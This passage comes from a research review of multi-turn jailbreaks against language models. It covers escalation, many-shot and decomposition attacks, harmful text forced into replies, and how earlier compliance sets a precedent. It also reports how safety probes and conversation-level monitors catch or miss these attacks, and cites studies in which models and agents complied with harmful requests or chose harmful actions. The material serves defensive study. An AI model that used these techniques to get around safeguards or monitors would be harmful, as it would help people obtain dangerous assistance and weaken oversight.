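Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion when they looked at the end of the user's message instead. They ran three multi-turn attacks (Crescendo, ActorBreaker under its other name, ActorAttack, and X-Teaming) on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For harmful and harmless conversations on matching topics, they computed the direction

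$$v = \overline{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each term is the average internal vector at the end of the final message. A new message scores higher the further its vector points along *v*. They measured how well these scores separate harmful from harmless cases by the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

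Separation was weak early in the attacks and much better in the middle and late turns, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. It was best when the model read the full conversation, and removing the history generally made it worse, so some of the information about harm was in the earlier messages. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

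They also compared successful attacks with failed ones to obtain a second direction, which served as a proxy for refusal. It was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. Research on single messages had found that harmfulness and refusal are partly separate, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and suggests that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harm signal may remain.

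This doesn't necessarily contradict the Microsoft results. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes on single messages and found that conversations looked benign. In the later study, the clearest separation came from directions computed on conversations. The model may have enough information to tell that a conversation is harmful, but in a form that single-turn safety training never connected to refusal. That would fit the training studies, in which models were able to refuse late in a conversation but often did not.

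But a direction can separate two groups even if the model doesn't use it. Attack programs wrote the harmful conversations, so the direction could reflect the programs' style as well as their aims. Husieva and Alvarez point out that later messages may also simply be more explicit. Their analysis is correlational. To test whether the harm signal can cause a refusal, researchers would have to strengthen it partway through an attack and see whether the model refuses.

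### When the model has to infer the aim

If unstated aims are the problem, models should also fail to refuse short single messages whose aim they have to infer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, by Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, tested this on 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded.

Fu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and presented each in four ways. In one, the text contained the full request. In the others, it contained two to four incomplete statements that the model had to combine, and the closing question was neutral throughout. They used the statements alone, then scattered them through books to reach 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of safe replies, with the three kinds of incomplete statement averaged together:

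| Model | Aim stated, 64,000 tokens | Aim inferred, no added text | Aim inferred, 16,000 tokens | Aim inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Average of all 15 | 95 | 55 | 43 | 42 |

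In short, single-turn prompts with no added text, every model responded safely when the harmful aim was stated openly, but the average safety rate fell to 55% when the model had to infer the aim. Adding 64,000 tokens lowered the rate by another 13 points when the aim was unstated, but by only five when it was stated. Length therefore matters more when the model also has to work out what the user wants, although the pattern varies by model. GPT-OSS-120B lost 51 points, while Qwen3-Next-80B became safer.

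These figures probably make the models look safer than they are. A reply counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest of five harm scores, so partly harmful replies and failed attempts counted as safe.

GPT-OSS-20B could evidently piece together aims that had been broken up, but often did not refuse when the result was harmful, so the puzzle's difficulty does not explain the models' failures. When Fu and colleagues gave it harmless aims broken up in the same way, it reconstructed 95 to 100% of them. With harmful aims at 64,000 tokens, 40% of its replies on the most demanding kind were safe.

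More reasoning before the reply made safe replies much more common. With 64,000 tokens of added text, GPT-OSS-120B replied safely 12% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, 40% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. With no added text, the rate rose from 72% at the lowest setting to 92% at the highest. The written reasoning of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B suggests why. With 16,000 tokens of added text, it replied safely only 7% of the time at the lowest setting. In 72.7% of cases, it combined the pieces without recognising the aim as harmful, and in another 20.3% it complied but included a warning. At the highest setting, those shares fell to 13% and 10%.

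Both kinds of failure occur, and missing the harm was more common in this model. But the written reasoning is only a partial record of what the model computes. A model could internally represent an aim as harmful without mentioning it, which would be consistent with what Husieva and Alvarez found.

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, compared how often models gave harmful help when a harmful aim was stated in one message and when it was spread over a conversation. For the conversations, they wrote plans that split each aim into about four steps, and a language model played the user. On 132 test scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help in 9.85% of cases with a single message and 86.36% with a conversation. The rates were 0.76% and 42.42% for Qwen3-4B, and 0% and 14.39% for GPT-5-mini.

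GPT-5-mini's measured single-message rate was zero, and extra attempts at that rate can't produce its 14.39% result. With only 132 scenarios, though, the true single-message rate could be slightly above zero. A conversation also gives the judge more replies in which to find harm, and some of the intermediate steps may be easier to carry out than the full task.

### Subject matter against length

If content matters more than length, conversations of equal length on different subjects should affect a model differently. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a model's character rather than its refusals. It measured when chat models depart from their default character, a helpful assistant.

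The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' average internal vectors. They subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

Three other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models being tested stayed within the assistant's normal range in coding and writing conversations, but moved steadily away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or pressing the model about its own nature. The number of turns was similar, so turn count alone could not have caused the drift. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues don't report controlling for the number of tokens, which may have differed between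 topics.

They also tested how well the meaning of the user's latest message predicted each reply's position on the axis and its shift from the previous reply. The message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in the shift. The model's position thus depended mainly on what the user had just said rather than on its previous position. This makes it unlikely that each turn weakens the character a little further, although the user's latest message also depends on the conversation so far.

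A model can also move back toward the assistant's range during a conversation. In one conversation, the user first assigned Qwen a criminal character, and the model gave unethical answers. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the runs.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tested whether the character a model plays is related to how often it gives harmful answers. They used 2,750 first turns, in which a model played a character and answered an unrelated question, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the model answered the harmful questions, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Replies at the assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The character also mattered, since a demon gave more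 harmful answers than an angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

They then tested whether keeping the model in character makes it safer. At several layers, they replaced the internal vector *h* with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where *v* is the Assistant Axis and τ a minimum value. If the model's position on the axis is below τ, the formula moves it up to τ, and otherwise it changes nothing. This cut harmful replies to jailbreaks based on an assigned character by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ordinary tests.

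These results explain failures in role-play attacks and conversations with distressed users better than they explain failures under escalation attacks. An escalation attack can consist largely of requests for explanations and practical instructions, and such requests kept the models in character as assistants. A model under that kind of attack may comply because it is acting as a helpful assistant and nothing in the conversation looks unusual.

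### Monitors that read the whole conversation

If the harm is visible only across several turns, a separate monitor that reads all of them might catch what the chat model misses. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting multi-turn jailbreaks, notes that most classifiers are designed for single turns and cannot use the earlier conversation.

Probes can have the same limitation. When Zou and colleagues stopped the model's reply as soon as a probe flagged any token, the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B across five single-turn tests fell from 32.6% to 6.8%. The Microsoft results suggest that such a probe would miss much of a harmful reply at the end of an escalation. *NeuroFilter* (2026) describes a method that instead tracks how far the model's internal vector moves from one turn to the next, which could reveal a conversation's direction even if each message looks harmless.

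Giving an existing classifier the full history is not enough, however. Guo, Xu and Ritter did this with several safety classifiers and compared them with TrajSafe, a small monitor that they trained on whole conversations. Before each reply, TrajSafe can do nothing or give the chat model an instruction, such as to ask about the user's purpose, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. Its training rewarded safe outcomes, silence in harmless conversations and only one or two interventions in harmful ones. The classifiers in this table checked only the user's side before each reply, and all figures are in per cent:

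| Protection | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful help | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests refused | GPT-5-mini: harmful help | GPT-5-mini: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.36 | 8.90 | 14.39 | 12.33 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.27 | 33.56 | 9.09 | 34.93 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 29.55 | 55.48 | 6.06 | 53.42 |
| TrajSafe | 9.85 | 11.64 | 0.76 | 15.07 |

TrajSafe did much better on both counts, and added 34% to the time per turn, compared with 90% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. The test favoured TrajSafe in two ways. Its training conversations came from the same benchmark as the test, though from different scenarios. Also, when a classifier flagged something, the system only warned the chat model, which could still comply, whereas a real filter might have blocked the reply. On harmful tasks from AgentHarm, which TrajSafe had not trained on, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful help from 73.08%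 to 15.38%, about half the rate with GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. Guo, Xu and Ritter did not test attackers who knew about the monitor and tried to evade it.

Anthropic has tested a related change against people trying to jailbreak its models. Its older system used one classifier for the user's input and another that judged the model's output in isolation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both with a single classifier that judges each reply in the context of the conversation. Testers looked for jailbreaks that would work on most of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate.

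The counts are too small to confirm the improvement. At the old rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and they would have found two or fewer by chance about a fifth of the time. A two-stage version that used less compute did about as well, with five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, which makes a real improvement more likely. In more than 1,700 hours of testing on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that drew highly detailed answers to all eight questions. That system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues did not report multi-turn attacks separately, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the benefit came from reading several turns.

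A monitor also has to raise the alarm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues ran 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, some of which involved decomposition attacks. Their best approach, which judges the agent's actions rather than the text of the conversation, distinguished harmful decompositions from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.95. They then counted an alarm as correct only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that accomplished the user's goal, typically a span of about ten messages. An earlier alarm would interrupt work that still looks legitimate, and a later one would come too late to prevent the harm. All the monitors did poorly on this test.

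## How earlier replies become a precedent

By the last turn of a multi-turn attack, the transcript usually contains several replies in which the model helped the user. In most of the text that models learn to continue, a speaker who has answered four questions also answers the fifth. The earlier replies could therefore act as a precedent and make a refusal less likely.

This could happen in two ways. One is in-context learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to examples in its context without any change to its weights. A model that has just read ten English words with their French translations will usually translate the eleventh. Examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests could teach compliance in the same way. If so, the effect should grow with the number of examples, and it shouldn't matter much who wrote them.

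The other way an earlier reply can set a precedent is that the model keeps its answers consistent with its own previous text. In that case, a single reply might be enough, but it should have more influence when the transcript presents it as the model's own.

### Learning from hundreds of examples

The clearest evidence for in-context learning comes from many-shot attacks, which put a long series of invented exchanges before the real request. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested these attacks at Anthropic on models that are now several generations old. Against Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with five examples and worked consistently with 256. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

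The effect followed a power law. If *n* is the number of examples, then on average

$$-\log P(\text{harmful reply}) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

*C* sets the starting point of the curve, α sets how quickly the model learns from the examples, and *K* is a level below which the curve never falls. When *K* is zero, taking logarithms again gives a straight line:

$$\log\big(-\log P\big) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

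A developer can lower the risk by raising the line's starting point or by flattening its slope. The difference matters a lot in long prompts, as the following table shows for a single request. The constants are invented, and *K* is zero.

| Invented model | P with 1 example (%) | P with 16 (%) | P with 256 (%) | Examples needed to reach 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: *C* = 8, α = 0.4 | 0.03 | 7.1 | 42 | 256 |
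| Higher start: *C* = 16, α = 0.4 | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 18 | About 1,450 |
| Flatter slope: *C* = 8, α = 0.2 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 7.1 | About 65,500 |

The higher starting point makes the model look almost perfectly safe with one example, but an attacker can overcome it with less than six times the original number of examples. Halving the slope doesn't change the result with one example, but the attacker then needs 256 times the original number.

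Anil and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made models more resistant to short prompts, but each additional example still increased the likelihood of a harmful reply at about the same rate. Training on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, paired with harmless replies, had a similar effect.

The same kind of curve appeared on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions, which suggests that the attack uses the model's general ability to learn from examples. Swapping the user and assistant labels changed the curve's starting point but not its slope. The model evidently learned from the pattern even when the harmful answers were labeled as the user's, so this effect doesn't depend on the model treating the answers as its own.

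The subject of the examples also mattered. When the final request was about deception, examples only about discrimination had no effect, but examples covering many other harmful subjects worked as well as examples about deception.

A five-turn conversation has only four replies before the last message, and in gradual escalation most of them are harmless. Claude 2.0's results with five examples suggest that in-context learning alone would have little effect in a conversation that short. However, combining the examples with another type of jailbreak reduced the number needed, and an escalation attack has other advantages, such as an unstated aim.

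### Later work on the slope

Training can make added examples less effective, at least in a small model. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples that included ordinary conversations, number puzzles, and many-shot attacks ending in a proper refusal or a polite answer. On one set of harmful requests, each preceded by 48 examples, two judges rated 54 to 56% of the original model's replies appropriate, compared with 98% after the training. In attacks that encouraged the model to insult the user, the share rose from 3 to 4% to at least 97%.

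The model could still learn a new task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. But judges preferred the original model's replies in long, ordinary conversations, though they found nothing inappropriate in the new model's replies.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anthropic's result to their training data, in which half the attacks used made-up speaker labels. Attack length may also explain the difference, since they trained on attacks with up to 49 or 65 examples and tested with up to 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained with up to ten and tested with up to 30. The flatter slope may therefore not hold for attacks much longer than those in training. On one set of requests some slope remained, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, four times what fits in the model's context window.

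*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) describes these curves another way. It treats the model as assigning a probability to each of several possible tasks and updating those probabilities with each example. Its formula has separate terms for the initial probability of each task and for how efficiently the model learns from examples. The formula fitted results from small GPT-2 models as accurately as earlier scaling laws did. In these terms, Anthropic's training lowered the initial probability of harmful compliance, but the model still updated not much more slowly than before.

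### Harmless examples are not the same

If the model learned only that "the assistant complies", harmless exchanges would help an attacker as much as harmful ones. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this by placing up to 128 earlier turns, all with helpful answers, before each of 1,404 harmful requests and varying how many of those turns were harmful.

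Three of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, complied more often as the harmful share of earlier turns rose. The effect was statistically significant with only four earlier turns. GPT-OSS-20B hardly changed even with 128 earlier turns.

Adding harmless turns while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed made Llama and Gemma comply less. It made no clear difference to OLMo and slightly raised compliance in GPT-OSS-20B. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful answers strengthen the model's character as a harmless assistant. But the extra turns also made the context longer, so the models may have paid less attention to the harmful examples.

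The effect of harmless turns also depended on training. An early version of OLMo, fine-tuned only to imitate good replies, complied more with harmful requests after more harmless turns. The effect disappeared after its developers trained it to prefer better replies over worse ones. Most current chat models get this second kind of training, so a few turns of ordinary help probably don't weaken their refusals by themselves.

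Recent examples mattered most. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless turns, Gemma's compliance was 35 percentage points higher when the harmful ones came last than when they came first. The gap was about 19 points for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Gradual escalation also puts the most questionable replies last, just before the final request.

### Consistency within one reply

The clearest evidence for the second route, consistency with the model's own text, comes from within single replies. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply, which they called shallow safety alignment. If something forces the reply to open with agreement, the model often goes on to comply, because its later predictions are still close to those it made before safety training.

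Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, try to explain why the training stays so shallow. They define autoregressive consistency as a model's tendency to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken. Formally, for a request *x* and a reply *y*, and for any small number ε, there is a position *t<sub>c</sub>* in the reply after which

$$p(y_{t+1} \mid x,\ y_{1},\ldots,y_{t}) > 1 - \varepsilon$$

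Once a reply is far enough along, each next token is almost certain. This holds for harmful replies as well as refusals.

When a developer trains a model to imitate a refusal, the loss for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. Training changes the token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. This factor is 0.98 if the first word of the refusal has a probability of 0.02, but only 0.01 if a word near the end already has a probability of 0.99. Training therefore mainly teaches the model to start a refusal, and the model completes it through its existing tendency to continue what it has begun. Lyu and colleagues prove that DPO also concentrates its changes on the early tokens, provided that the consistency condition holds.

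To check that condition, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with one refusal and one harmful reply, and measured the probabilities that two Llama models without safety training gave to each token. For both kinds of reply, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. However, they count a probability of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language, where many words could come next. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so these measurements are better evidence that the push shrinks than that it falls nearly to zero.

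The experiments on trained models are more convincing. Lyu and colleagues forced 50 tokens of harmful text into Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply, either at the start or partway through a refusal, and measured how often the model continued harmfully after three kinds of training:

| Training | Harmful text at the start (%) | Harmful text partway through a refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4 | 80.4 |
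| Refusals that follow a harmful opening | 9.0 | 22.3 |
| Refusals that follow harmful text at any point | 11.0 | 3.4 |

The model with ordinary training was not protected by having already begun a refusal. The third method helped in both positions, which suggests that a model can learn to stop a harmful reply wherever it starts.

All of this concerns text within one reply, so extending it to a conversation is an inference. In a conversation, a new user message separates each reply from the last, and the model has to choose an opening again. Shallow safety training has its strongest effect on that opening, so each new turn could be another opportunity to refuse, unless the earlier replies change how the model begins.

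### From one reply to the next

Earlier answers do affect later ones, even when the change is a single word. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. He fixed the first answer as "Yes" or "No" and measured

$$\kappa = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{No})$$

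where *ℓ* is the log-odds that the model answers "Yes" to the second question. Everything else in the two transcripts was identical, so any difference had to come from the first answer.

The first answer changed each model's internal vectors along one direction. When Armstrong removed the variation along that direction, at most 17% of the effect remained in any model. Removing a random direction left most of the effect intact in the chat models.

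This is good causal evidence that one reply influences the next, but giving an answer did not always make the same answer more likely the next time. For some pairs of questions, answering "Yes" to the first made "Yes" to the second less likely, and changing the system prompt reversed the effect for most pairs in one Qwen model. The questions asked for opinions, and none involved a harmful request.

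*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested whether a previous answer influences a model more when it is presented as the model's own. Wang and Koch gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, along with a position that differed from the model's usual one, and attributed that position to the model, the user or another AI. The models generally shifted further towards the position when it was presented as their own earlier judgement. In-context learning from the content alone would not produce that difference. However, Wang and Koch described the earlier answer in the prompt instead of placing it in the transcript as a reply.

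Authorship seems to matter less when the earlier content is harmful. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) presents the same harmful answers either as a model's earlier replies or as records returned by a tool. With a neutral final message, a Gemini and a Grok model continued the harmful behaviour in their next answer in no more than 4.8% of cases, even when the earlier answers appeared as their own. An explicit instruction to continue the pattern raised the rate sharply when the answers appeared as the model's own. The instruction also worked with tool records on Gemini but largely failed on Grok.

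### When the prompt asks for consistency

A similar contrast appears in decisions by AI agents. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, wrote 100 scenarios in which three harmful actions had already taken place and the model had to choose the next one. Two of the four options were safe. He ran 17 models with a neutral system prompt, then added one sentence requiring them to stay consistent with the earlier strategy. In a control, the sentence stayed but all three earlier actions were safe. The table shows how often five of the models chose a harmful action, in per cent:

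| Model | Harmful history, neutral prompt | Harmful history, told to be consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 100 |

In the control, no model chose a harmful action more than 8% of the time, so the instruction alone did not cause the failures. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 changed their behavior only when they had both the instruction and the harmful history. The smaller Claude and GPT models were much less affected than the larger ones. Perhaps they were safer here simply because they followed the consistency instruction less closely in general.

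The models also needed different amounts of history. When told to be consistent, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 4% with no harmful earlier actions to 100% with one. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below with one harmful earlier action and reached 76% with two.

Gemini and DeepSeek often continued the harmful course without being told to, which fits the precedent account better. But Rodríguez Salgado did not test a safe history with the neutral prompt, so it is unclear how often these models would have chosen harmful actions without a harmful history. Gemini's rate fell from 76% to 47% when he reordered the options, so their order explains part of its result. The history was also only a description of past actions in the user's message, so the experiment tests whether a model follows a course set out for it more than whether it stays consistent with its own replies.

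### The same request after compliance or refusal

The most direct test changes the earlier replies and keeps the final request the same. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, using cybersecurity questions from a public forum and eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They chose 50 questions whose purpose was unclear, such as ones that could help either a security tester or an attacker. Before each question, they put two invented replies that either accepted or refused an earlier copy of the question.

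The models fully complied 75.3% of the time when they received the question alone, 81.0% after the acceptances, and 57.8% after the refusals. Replacing the refusals with acceptances changed 106 of 400 replies to full compliance and 13 the other way. Seven of the eight models complied more often after acceptances than after refusals.

Refusals therefore moved the models about three times as far from the direct rate as acceptances did. The models already answered three quarters of the questions, which left less room for an increase. The questions were also ambiguous rather than openly harmful, so the six-point rise may not apply to requests that a model firmly refuses.

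In a smaller control with 20 questions, compliance was 41.9% after refusals, 67.5% after acceptances of an unrelated task and 76.9% after acceptances of the same task. Most of the gap between the refusal and same-task results did not depend on the model having seen an answer to the same question. But without a compliance rate for these 20 questions when asked directly, the unrelated acceptances may have done little more than avoid the effect of a refusal.

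Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues in which invented compliance had a larger effect. GPT-5 mini's non-refusal rate for an objectionable request rose from 32.7% under control conditions to 65.8% after a scripted exchange in which it had already complied with a smaller request. The scripted reply was a step towards the final request, as earlier replies are in gradual escalation.

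Helpful replies don't always have this effect. Yang and colleagues also wrote dialogues in which the assistant explained a task, assessed whether it was feasible and gave a limited demonstration. The user then asked for another version. Full compliance fell from 74.2% for the original request alone to 57.2% after the dialogue, although two of the GPT-5.6 models complied more. Even some harmless requests no longer received a full answer. The limited demonstration may have set a precedent for limited help, or the earlier discussion may have made the purpose of the request clearer. More than half of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant.

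### Refusals as precedent

If complying makes a model more likely to comply again, refusing should make it more likely to refuse again. Yang and colleagues' results fit this prediction. The models weren't simply copying the last reply, since they still answered 397 of 400 clearly harmless requests after invented refusals. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that a refusal inserted at different points in an attack conversation consistently lowered compliance with the same final request.

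Naturally occurring refusals show a larger difference but are harder to interpret. Jordan cites a study by Singhania and colleagues in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall, but only 6.6% of the time when the first reply was a refusal. The requests a model refuses in its first reply tend to be the most obviously harmful ones, which would have been harder to get answered anyway.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether agents would keep to a rule over two turns, with and without pressure to break it. A DeepSeek model kept to the rule on the second turn in 25% of cases when there had been no pressure on the first, and in 95% after it had resisted a manager's pressure. A Kimi model that had broken the rule corrected itself after a neutral question 62% of the time if it had broken it without pressure, but 20% of the time if it had done so under pressure. The earlier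 decision may have acted as a precedent, but the transcripts before the second turn also differed, and a model that resisted strong pressure once may have been in a situation where it was likely to resist again anyway.

Refusals have less effect when they come early in a long prompt. Anil and colleagues put examples of refusals before a many-shot attack with 205 harmful examples, and the attack's success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. This is probably because the refusals were the text furthest from the final request, and Dai and Patel found that recent examples matter most. Warnings placed both before and after the same attack reduced its success rate to 2%.

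Jordan's own experiment used refusals that the models had really given. Nine models received a large request, which they usually refused, and then a smaller version of it. The smaller request asked for a critical opinion, such as which institution of a certain kind deserved a particular accusation. For comparison, Jordan also asked it directly and after a harmless factual question that the model had answered. The table gives the percentage of smaller requests that each model answered:

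| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless answer | After refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
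| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

A refusal made the next refusal more likely on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less likely on four other Claude models. Jordan suggests that a model stays consistent with what its refusal covered. For example, a model that has declined to rank every institution and insult anyone who disagrees can still offer one cautious opinion without contradicting itself.

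Results on another set of requests fit this explanation. These requests came from standard tests, and models sometimes refused them and sometimes answered. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and a refusal of such a request also covers a smaller version of it. None of the six models tested became significantly more compliant after refusing the larger request, and Opus 5 became 13.3 percentage points less compliant. Attackers usually want usable content, so these results are probably a better guide to jailbreaks than the results on opinions.

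All nine models answered the next request less often after giving a harmless answer, which is harder to explain if any compliance sets a precedent for more. Perhaps a factual answer sets a precedent for sticking to facts, which would make a model more reluctant to give an accusatory opinion. Together with the results for Llama and Gemma, the drop suggests that a reply sets a precedent for similar replies, and that help with something harmless doesn't automatically count as similar.

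### The comparison with people

Psychologists have studied comparable effects in people since the 1960s. In the foot-in-the-door technique, agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. In the door-in-the-face technique, refusing a large request makes a person more likely to agree to a smaller one. In the original door-in-the-face field experiment, half of the people who refused the larger request agreed to the smaller one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller request.

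Researchers have borrowed these names for attacks on language models because the requests come in the same order, but that doesn't show that the causes are the same. Explanations for people refer to a wish to stand by a commitment, guilt about refusing, or an obligation to return a concession. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the researchers invented the earlier replies, so the models had made no commitment, yet those replies still changed their answers. Jordan's results also differ too much between models to fit a single human explanation, and the effect of refusing a larger request even changes direction between Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An operator can also remove the precedent completely by deleting a reply from the transcript, whereas a person would still remember having agreed.

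## Experiments that set the explanations against one another

Most results so far fit more than one of the five explanations. To tell the explanations apart, researchers can change only one feature of an attack and check which explanation predicted the outcome. The table gives the predictions for six such changes. The first column covers the gap between multi-turn and single-turn attacks, and the other columns cover the attack success rate.

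| Explanation | Equal budgets | Neutral padding | Safety instruction repeated late | Same conversation sent as one message | Earlier replies replaced by neutral text | Training on multi-turn dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts | Gap closes | Same | Lower | Lower if the earlier turns were real tries | Same | Lower |
| Attention dilution | Gap stays | Higher | Lower | Same | Same if the length is kept | Lower |
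| Short-exchange training | Gap stays | Higher if extra tokens are the problem | Lower | Lower if extra turns are the problem | Same | Lower |
| Intent spread over turns | Gap stays | Same | Lower | Lower if the aim is easier to see in one message | About the same | Lower |
| Precedent | Gap stays | Same | Lower | Lower if the replies must appear as the model's own | Lower | Lower |

Giving a single-turn attacker as many attempts and as much feedback as a multi-turn attacker tests whether a larger budget explains the gap in success rates. If the gap closes, the other four explanations aren't needed. Zhang and colleagues found that budgets do matter, but if some of the gap remains, this test doesn't identify its cause.

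Neutral padding adds text without adding attempts, hidden aims or earlier replies, so a rise in success would suggest dilution or training on short inputs, but wouldn't show which. Chen and colleagues came closer to separating the two in their LongGuard tests of safety classifiers, where they lengthened a text while keeping all of it unsafe.

Replacing the model's earlier replies tests the precedent explanation. The new text has to be as long as the old, because deleting the replies would also shorten the context, which should lower the success rate under the dilution explanation too. The user's messages also have to convey the aim without the original replies. In the Microsoft study, hiding the earlier replies had mixed effects.

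Sending the whole conversation as one message tests whether an attack needs separate turns or only the text. Dilution predicts no change, because nearly all the text remains. The other explanations' predictions depend on the version. If examples of compliance influence a model wherever they appear, one message should work as well as five turns, but if the model is staying consistent with replies marked as its own, one message should work less well.

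The remaining two changes do not distinguish between the explanations. A late safety instruction makes up for lost attention, but it also competes with the precedent set by earlier replies, prompts the model to check for a hidden aim, and lowers the attack's chance of success on each try. Split-softmax adds no text, but like training on multi-turn dialogues, it could help whatever causes the failure.

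### The same attack in one message or several

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) tested the same attacks in single-turn and multi-turn form. They divided 382 prompts, each disguising a harmful request with a code, among eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all now several generations old. They sent each prompt to its model once as a single message and once in pieces over several turns. The request was complete only with the last piece, so the extra turns gave the attacker no extra tries. The researchers judged the replies by hand.

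The attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in one message and 24.1% of the time over several. This three-point gap is much smaller than the gaps in studies that let the attacker adapt and try again.

The averages hide large differences between models. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in one message. Of those that worked on GPT-3.5, none worked only over several turns and 33.3% worked only in one message.

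Some of these mismatches are probably due to chance, because each prompt ran only once in each format. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success regardless of format, two thirds of the pairs with at least one success would succeed in only one format. The numbers for each model are also small. The percentages for Claude 3 Opus match 5 and 1 out of 12 successful attacks. If those were the counts, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time.

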